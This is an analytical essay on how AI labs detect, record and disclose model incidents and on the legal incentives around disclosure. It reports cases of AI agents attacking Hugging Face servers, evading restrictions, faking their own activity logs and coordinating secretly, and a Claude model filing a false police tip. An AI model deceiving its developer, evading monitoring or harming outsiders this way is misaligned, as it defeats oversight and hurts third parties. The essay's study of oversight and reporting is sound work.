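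Bonta also faults OpenAI for failing to disclose incidents. His suit alleges that OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27, about a third at most. Companies often leave out minor or repetitive cases, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI hid the worst ones. A court will have to decide whether the omission misled anyone.

A lab's lawyers could draw opposite lessons from this. They may advise the lab to publish less if they focus on the October disclosure, but if they focus on the 80 and the 27, they may advise it to publish everything, or to stop making safety promises that its records contradict. They might even suggest keeping fewer records. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable", and a file of earlier incidents makes the next one easier to foresee. But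 a lab with no file would struggle to show that it had been careful, and ignorance is a much weaker defense if courts also ask what the lab should have known.

The possible penalties are hard to estimate because they depend on how a court counts violations. California wants $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every proven violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each entity, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company of this size. If it counted one violation by each entity for each of a million misled customers, the total would be $5 billion. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change how it operates.

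OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single the company out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published since the attack. California's suit doesn't name Anthropic, which had disclosed similar incidents. But OpenAI's attack involved hundreds of agents over about two and a half days, so scale alone could explain why the suit names OpenAI and not Anthropic.

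### A false tip to the police

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic published a report on unintended actions its models had taken on real websites during tests and internal use. Some models had exploited software flaws on outside servers or worked around restrictions to reach data available only for a fee. The case that attracted the most attention was much simpler and involved a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, whose job was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it came across a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and filled in the tip form.

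Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model's claim to have seen "someone matching the description" near the scene, though the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it hadn't prohibited submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it.

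The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticized Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident. Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the police as saying that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families". The police objected to both the tip and the delay, which they called unacceptable, but not to the disclosure itself. A faster report would have answered part of their complaint.

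Still, Anthropic would probably have heard nothing from the police if it had never looked, because the tip was sitting in a spam folder and didn't mention an AI model. This is very close to the invented example. The fault was unlikely to surface and finding it had a noticeable downside, but Anthropic published anyway. Its July search also shows how easily a lab can miss something recent. The search began five days after the false tip but covered only security tests, and the tip came from a different kind of exercise.

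In response, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behavior. In July it had stopped only its security tests. The wider ban protects outsiders, but it also prevents Anthropic from testing what its models do on the real internet. Since models may act differently when they think their surroundings are fake, a long ban could leave Anthropic with fewer incidents to disclose and less knowledge of how its models behave.

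### What drew the regulators

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The investigation began in the summer, so Anthropic's October report can't have caused it. The July disclosures might have, but the agency was looking at consumer protection broadly and may have had other reasons.

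| Action | Did the authorities depend on the lab to learn of the problem? | What probably drew the action |
|---|---|---|
| Letter from the Iowa-led states to OpenAI | Partly. Hugging Face announced the attack, and OpenAI named itself | The attack |
| California's lawsuit against OpenAI | Partly, for the same reason. OpenAI's later reports and its answers to investigators added evidence | The attack, then the gap between OpenAI's promises and its record |
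| FTC subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic | Unclear | Unclear, but not Anthropic's October report |
| Philadelphia police's criticism of Anthropic | Yes | The false tip and the delay, which Anthropic's disclosure revealed |

The most severe action followed the most serious harm, which should reassure a lab that finds something minor. The reaction to Claude Opus 4's behavior in tests is still the best example of people punishing a lab only for disclosing, and it came from social media users rather than regulators. But the table's distinctions are harder to see from inside a company. An executive who reads that Bonta quoted OpenAI's own research in a lawsuit may not consider whether Bonta would have sued without it.

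So far, neither lab seems to have investigated less in response. Anthropic searched much more widely after its first disclosure brought bad publicity, and it published the less flattering explanation it found. This counts against the strongest version of the economists' prediction, at least for large labs under close public attention. It is weak evidence about smaller labs that get little public attention. California's suit is also recent, and a lab that quietly drops a planned test because of it will leave no public trace.

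### Findings that labs keep to themselves

The economists' models suggest that companies will study problems when they are free to stay silent about the results. Google provides two examples of a lab studying a problem and then withholding the result, although the first also involved decisions about what to study.

In December 2020 Paresh Dave and Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review for research on "sensitive topics". Google asked researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing subjects such as face analysis or the classification of people by race, gender or political affiliation. In at least three cases, it asked authors not to portray its technology negatively. A senior manager told researchers writing a paper on content recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone".

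Asking scientists to soften a finished paper affects only what the public reads, but a consultation before research begins can affect what the company learns. A scientist who expects months of argument may choose an easier subject, even if nobody forbids the original one. But Reuters' examples mostly concerned wording, so they are better evidence that Google edited its findings than that it prevented research.

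The second example comes from April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. Seven current and former research scientists described stricter vetting and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. A current employee said the company had blocked a paper showing that Google's Gemini model was less capable or less safe than rivals such as GPT-4. But the same person said it had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT, because publishing it might have looked like retaliation. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers about security vulnerabilities and said it published them under a responsible disclosure policy.

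Competition explains most of this better than fear of lawsuits does, because an embargo on promising methods protects Google's lead whether or not the methods have faults. The Gemini paper is the exception, if the employee was right. Even then, Google DeepMind had run the comparison, so it knew about the weakness and could work on it. Its customers were worse off because they chose a model without that information.

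METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's August risk report drew on examples that Anthropic shared with METR but left out of the public version. Those examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is consistent with Polinsky and Shavell's model, in which companies publish favorable results and withhold unfavorable ones. But one case can't establish a pattern, and Anthropic may have withheld the examples because they could help someone evade its monitoring. Anthropic also didn't stop METR from publishing its conclusion.

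METR ran into the problem again in November, when it assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That is a plausible safety reason but also a good commercial one, and outsiders can't tell how much each one mattered. Readers can see METR's estimate, but they have to trust METR that the evidence supports it.

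### What a lab has to tell investors

A company that sells shares to the public loses some of this freedom. Before listing in the US, it files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, that describes its business and its main risks. In an amended S-1 dated November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models.

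Five days earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic's policy treats such acceleration as a danger, but many investors would see it as a reason to invest. The statement is therefore weak evidence that the company will tell investors about model behavior that might deter them.

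US securities rules create both incentives from the invented example. One rule requires companies to describe "known trends or uncertainties" that could materially affect their business. Like a duty to report known faults, it covers only what a company knows, so a lab that never runs a test has no result to disclose. But a company is liable to investors for a material falsehood in its registration statement, even if it made an honest mistake. A lab that wants to tell investors its safeguards work well therefore has a strong reason to check first, though it could also avoid the risk by describing them more vaguely.

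A vague warning to investors may not protect a company that already knows about a specific problem. In March 2018, Google found a bug in its social network Google+ that had exposed users' private data. According to the Wall Street Journal, Google's legal and policy staff warned in a memo that disclosure would probably bring "immediate regulatory interest". Google fixed the bug and told nobody outside the company. Its parent company, Alphabet, then assured investors in its quarterly reports that the risks it had already described had not materially changed.

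The Journal revealed the bug that October, and shareholders sued. A federal appeals court let part of the case proceed in 2021, and Alphabet agreed in 2024 to settle it for $350 million. Keeping the bug secret was expensive only because a newspaper found out, and the shareholders would have had a much weaker case if Google's engineers had never discovered the bug.

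## Practices that keep strange findings open to study

News of the Google+ bug reached Google's lawyers and went no further. Hospitals, airlines and software companies have practices that make a finding less likely to stall this way, and AI labs can adopt them for each of the six steps from noticing a surprise to publishing it. Any of these practices can fail under deadline or financial pressure. Researchers have studied some of them for decades, but hardly ever inside an AI lab.

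### Testing without a checklist

In open-ended testing, people use a model without a set list of questions. They might give it a long, messy job, or an impossible one, and read what it does. The testers who thought GPT-4o felt off were working this way. OpenAI employees were, in effect, doing the same when their everyday use of a long-running model exposed behavior that its evaluations had missed.

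Prepared tests mostly find failures that somebody has already imagined. Anthropic admitted in September 2026 that its testing before release had not shown how badly Claude Mythos 5 could behave. The company had never run a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet. It has since added one, which should catch a repeat of the failure, but it thinks other gaps probably remain.

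Open-ended testing is easy to cut because it has no natural end. A team with two days left will run the prepared questions, which produce a score, rather than explore and possibly find nothing. A lab can protect open-ended testing by setting aside hours for it in advance. It can also have testers write down their impressions before they see any A/B results, so that good results don't bias their judgment.

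### Recording oddities, and what the count means

Testers can use a log of unexplained behavior to record oddities they have no time to study. An entry needs only the date, the model version, a link to the transcript and a line about what was strange. It stays open until somebody finds the cause or a named person decides that the lab doesn't need to know it. A single tester's report of a goblin may seem merely funny, but the same entry for three models in a row is evidence of a fault in training.

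Most of the strange findings a lab records will be harmless, but the lab should keep the records anyway. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reviews incident reporting in nine American industries and cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. A hospital that recorded only major harm would have missed nearly all of these incidents.

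Managers can easily misread the number of entries. Amy Edmondson, an organizational researcher, showed this in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), a study of eight nursing units at two hospitals. She asked staff about their teamwork and managers, and found that the better-led units had higher recorded rates of medication errors, the opposite of what she expected. The rates ranged from about 2 to about 24 errors per 1,000 patient-days. A second researcher, who didn't know the results, then observed the units and interviewed their staff. Nurses tended to discuss mistakes openly in the units with high recorded rates and to fear punishment in those with low rates.

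The number of recorded errors depends on how many errors people make and what share of them they reveal. Suppose one unit makes 10 errors and reveals 80% of them, while another makes 20 and reveals 20%. The first records 8 errors and the second records 4, so a manager who looked only at the records would think the second unit was safer, even though it made twice as many errors.

Edmondson's study doesn't prove that the well-led units were safer, because it covered only eight units and she could not count the errors that nobody revealed. But it gives labs good reason to distrust a short log. A lab can check its log by having someone else search a sample of transcripts for oddities. If that person finds 50 and the log contains 10 of them, testers are recording about a fifth of the oddities. This works better than rewarding testers for long logs, because they would fill them with trivia.

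Such a check is possible only if the lab has kept its transcripts. Transcripts also let a lab ask new questions about old runs, which is how Anthropic found an attack it had missed for months. But lawyers may see them as a danger, and Wei and Heim warn that companies expecting lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on nuclear power in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that thorough documentation could significantly reduce an operator's liability. Whether records help or hurt a company probably depends on how careful it has been, which its lawyers may not know in advance. Setting a retention period before anything goes wrong at least stops them from deciding case by case which records to keep.

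### Giving testers the power to stop a launch

When a tester can only warn colleagues, investigating a strange finding depends on their courage as well as the tester's. A lab could instead let certain testers hold a release for a few days. The hold would start as soon as one of them asked for it, and an executive could end it early only by giving reasons in writing. Most vague warnings are false alarms, so a lab needs a response it can use often, and it can tolerate many more three-day holds than abandoned launches. The written reasons would also give a board or a court a record to read later.

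OpenAI promised something similar after the GPT-4o update, but outsiders can't tell how often it has delayed a launch because a tester asked. The right to stop a launch also does little good if testers are afraid to use it. A tester whose promotion depends on the product manager will rarely use it, and perhaps never after two false alarms, so testers should report to someone else. The lab could also publish how many holds testers requested each year and how often executives overruled them. If testers requested no holds across 30 launches, that would suggest either that the models were excellent or that the testers were afraid to ask.

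Formal rules can also replace judgment. Kierans and colleagues describe a study that found the governance of Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Serious safety problems persisted while formal compliance procedures continued.

### Time to investigate, and a way to write it up

Investigating odd behavior in an old model takes people away from building the next model. A lab can reserve some of its researchers' time for this work. In a group of 40, 5% would be two people. They couldn't study every entry in the log, and choosing by the harm done would have meant skipping the goblins. They would do better to start with behavior that keeps returning, or that appears where the training shouldn't have had any effect. The arrangement fails if managers reassign the two researchers before each launch, because many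 of the surprises appear then.

A post-mortem is blameless when the people writing it assume that everyone acted sensibly on what they knew, and ask what made the mistake easy to make. There is some evidence that fear of the consequences keeps people from reporting. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers couldn't use the reports in court. The survey only measured what physicians said they would do, but the result fits what Edmondson saw in the hospitals.

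Protecting people who report mistakes could leave nobody accountable. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely work for both learning and punishment, because the threat of a penalty deters the people whose information is needed. A lab can separate the two by not punishing honest mistakes or reports of them, while still disciplining anyone who hides or destroys evidence. Reports that omit names should still describe the decisions that were made. OpenAI admitted in its account of the GPT-4o update that it had made the wrong decision, but readers also needed to know how the testers' doubts were worded when they reached the people who approved the launch.

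A lab can also decide beforehand which events will trigger a post-mortem, such as a model reaching a computer outside its test, whether or not it does damage there.

### Deciding in advance what to publish

If a lab waits until it has seen a finding to decide whether to publish it, its lawyers and publicists will take part in the decision. Published criteria let the lab make most of that decision earlier, under less pressure. In September 2026 Anthropic said it was setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about model behavior beyond its system cards, with "clear criteria for what we report and when we report it". If the criteria are specific enough, METR or a court could later compare them with the company's records.

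Vague criteria would do little good. Wei and Heim report that when US rules were unclear about which documents on safety defects carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied the defects existed or gave regulators confusing answers. One later recalled cars for the faults it had denied. A lab also needs to commit to a minimum set of tests. Otherwise its criteria would give it a reason not to look, as the economists' models of disclosure predict.

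### Investigators who need an invitation

Outsiders can investigate too, if a lab lets them read transcripts and question staff. METR's inquiry at OpenAI corrected the company's explanation of the Hugging Face attack within weeks, which is good evidence that outside investigation works. But OpenAI decided what the investigators could examine, and according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the company limited them to 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, though it had detected irregular activity in May. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI said the inquiry left open what OpenAI knew and when.

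Lawrence Chan said that an evaluator who depends on voluntary access has to stay on the lab's good side. He also told Axios that short testing windows and limited access seemed to result from this dependence. A lab may withhold its next model from an evaluator who publishes a harsh report, and might give it to a gentler competitor. This risk can make evaluators more cautious even if no lab threatens them, and they may not notice the change. METR did notice, and admitted that worry about discouraging future invitations had influenced its drafting.

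Outside evaluators depend only partly on the labs they evaluate. METR has published conclusions that were awkward for both OpenAI and Anthropic, and a lab that shut it out afterward would have to explain why. But a young evaluation company with one large client is less free to publish conclusions that client would dislike.

The National Transportation Safety Board can investigate American transport accidents without an invitation from the companies involved. It can't regulate or fine those companies, and it lets them take part in the investigation. Wei and Heim report that this makes companies more willing to cooperate, because taking part gives them access to the evidence. A similar body for AI would need the legal power to demand transcripts and enough engineers to read them.

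### Researchers and users who find flaws

Many people outside the labs find flaws in released models, but some hesitate to report them because a company's terms of use may forbid the testing that exposed the flaw. Shayne Longpre and colleagues, in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), proposed that labs promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith and follow published rules. They also proposed a standard form for flaw reports and a shared center to pass each report to every developer whose models may have the same problem.

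The proposal copies a practice from software security, where many companies now thank or pay the hackers they once threatened. The comparison works less well for strange behavior, because engineers can usually agree that a security hole is closed, but it's much harder to agree that a model has stopped being manipulative. A lab under pressure can also limit the promise to problems like stolen passwords and leave out alarming conversations.

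Ordinary users also need a way to report problems. Wei and Heim found that some developers had no form for reporting harm, and that existing forms didn't always ask what had happened. The man who complained in 2022 that Microsoft's Sydney was rude had found a real problem, but he could report it only on a support forum.

### What state laws count as an incident

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy, lists four kinds of incident:

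- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm. The law reserves the term for risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
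- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so only the deception clause could apply. In July 2026 Arnold and Llerena thought one could argue both that the agents had deceived OpenAI and that the test was not designed to elicit this. They thought an increase in catastrophic risk would be hardest to establish, because the attack caused little financial damage and was far from causing mass harm. On August 10 Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told lawmakers that the attack "did not meet the threshold". About two weeks later METR reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This strengthens the argument that they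 deceived OpenAI but does little to settle whether the attack increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena also object that a lab has no duty to report until it knows whether a model was deceptive and how much the danger has grown. Finding this out is a large part of a report's purpose, and a lab that is unsure can conclude that it has nothing to report. Companies have used similar gaps in state data-breach laws. Wei and Heim cite a study of laws that exempted breaches of encrypted data from notification rules, under which companies stayed silent even if the thieves had also taken the key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell 13.1% in states that closed the loophole.

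A much broader definition has drawbacks too, since officials can't study thousands of trivial reports. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to cover every security breach at an AI company. That is reasonable, but if the aim is to learn from incidents, it is hard to defend a definition that leaves out the best-known AI incident of the year.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
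|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Usual deadline for a report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Its own whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports the shorter New York deadline, and a summary by the Illinois Senate Democrats gives the Illinois one. California and Illinois both cut the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million in California. Illinois has the same maximum for a first violation and allows up to $3 million for later ones, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

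The public may learn little even about incidents that labs report. Under California's SB 53, a report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. The public can't obtain these reports through a records request. According to CalMatters (2025), lawmakers and the governor can receive them, possibly with trade secrets removed. Starting in 2027, the state will also publish a yearly summary that doesn't identify the companies. SB 53 doesn't require labs to keep their transcripts.

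The Illinois audits will reach further into a lab's work. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and that the developer must publish a high-level summary. These rules should make evaluators less dependent on labs, but an auditor that hopes the lab will rehire it next year still has a reason to soften its criticism.

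### Changes since the attack

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes it would have covered the attack. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported in September that Newsom was reviving parts of the bill by executive order. Newsom has also signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors.

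On November 18, Governor Newsom's administration published further recommendations. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists broader incident reporting, safety standards set by the state, independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and state power to order an emergency shutdown. These are proposals, so SB 53's definition still stands. Mission Local reported that OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed SB 1047, now also want SB 53 strengthened.

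*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out SB 53, also says that California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It defends the law as a first step that produces evidence for later rules. That defense would be stronger if the law had produced some of the evidence about the summer's attacks. Most of that evidence came from METR and from companies that volunteered it.

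### What European rules require

The EU's AI Act covers more models than California's law. Kierans and colleagues explain that it presumes a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of such models must track and document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Under the Act, serious incidents include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights.

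The code of practice that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed adds reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. It allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face fits the European rules more easily than California's. But the Act mainly governs models on the European market, and one of the two models OpenAI used was an unreleased prototype. Wei and Heim also found the Act's definition of an incident somewhat ambiguous. The reports go to officials, so Europeans may learn no more from them than Californians learn from their state's reports.

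### Employees who speak out

When a manager doesn't act on a finding, an employee may have to report it to someone else. The former OpenAI staff and others who asked for a "right to warn" in 2024 complained that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes. SB 53 protects some reports even if nothing illegal has happened. It forbids a lab to punish a covered employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large labs must also offer an anonymous internal channel, tell each person who reports what they have done about it every month, and show the reports to their directors at least once a quarter.

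SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer in another department who comes across an alarming transcript has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers reports of legal violations. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that outside evaluation companies get no protection from retaliation, although they may be the first to see a model behave strangely.

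The danger must also meet the same threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Someone at OpenAI who believed that GPT-4o was feeding users' delusions would have struggled to meet it. Illinois also bans retaliation and requires an anonymous reporting channel. New York's lawmakers left whistleblower protection out of the final RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. None of these laws can do much for employees whose careers stall without any open retaliation.

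### How pilots report their own mistakes

American aviation has a system that removes most of the penalty for reporting safety problems. In 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain after its crew misunderstood air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain (NASA, 2017). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, had that information, but there was no system for sharing it with other airlines.

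The FAA started a reporting program in 1975 and received no reports in six months, according to the pilots' association AOPA. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that it couldn't collect the reports itself and suggested NASA, which has no power over pilots' licenses. NASA has run the system ever since, with money from the FAA.

FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out how it works. A pilot, mechanic or anyone else sends NASA a report with a strip that identifies the sender. NASA stamps the strip, returns it as a receipt without keeping a copy, and deletes identifying details from the report. The FAA can't use the report to punish anyone. If it learns of the mistake in some other way, it may still record a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a license if all of these conditions hold:

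- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident, and didn't reveal a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation for an earlier act within the past five years.
- The person sent the report within 10 days.

NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with names attached, so the immunity mainly rewards people for reporting near misses that might otherwise have gone unmentioned. Wei and Heim count more than two million reports since 1975, some with safety information that no other source provided. The total shows that people in aviation trust the system, but it doesn't measure how many crashes the system has prevented.

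The aviation model failed to transfer to American railroads. They got a similar program, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI labs would be more willing. The labs compete fiercely and guard technical details that others would need in order to learn from an incident. They also have almost no unions, which help to run some of aviation's other voluntary programs.

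Anonymity would be difficult too. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but a report about 1,200 agents sharing a secret message board would identify its lab immediately. Limited immunity on aviation's terms would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which was closer to an accident than a near miss. The idea has more promise for individual testers and contractors, who could report smaller oddities to a body that cannot fine their employer.

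### Registering tests in advance

Medical researchers could once run a trial, measure a dozen outcomes and emphasize whichever looked best. Registration makes this harder because researchers must publicly name the main outcome before the trial starts.

Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials funded by the US heart institute in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015). Among trials published before 2000, 17 of 30 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. After 2000, when registration had become standard, only 2 of 25 (8%) did. Other things also changed in those years, such as improvements in ordinary treatment, which make it harder for a new drug to do better. But 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome, and without registration they might have been reported as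 successes.

Before a launch, a lab could register its tests and the result that would delay the release, then publish every outcome. This would make it harder to drop a bad result or loosen a threshold after seeing the score. David Sacks complained that the prompt in Anthropic's blackmail study had been revised more than 200 times. Registering such tests would help outsiders judge them by showing which version of the prompt the researchers had planned to count.

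However, labs could evade registration more easily than medical researchers can. A large trial needs hospitals, ethics committees and thousands of patients, so it is hard to run in secret, whereas a lab can run a test in an afternoon and register it afterward if the result looks good. Medical journals can also refuse to publish an unregistered trial, but labs publish their own system cards, so no outside publisher can reject them.

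Registration also covers only what researchers planned to measure, so it doesn't cover surprises. In drug trials, a separate rule requires researchers to record every harmful event a patient suffers, whether or not they think the drug caused it. The nearest equivalent at an AI lab would be the log of unexplained behavior, which none of the three state laws requires.
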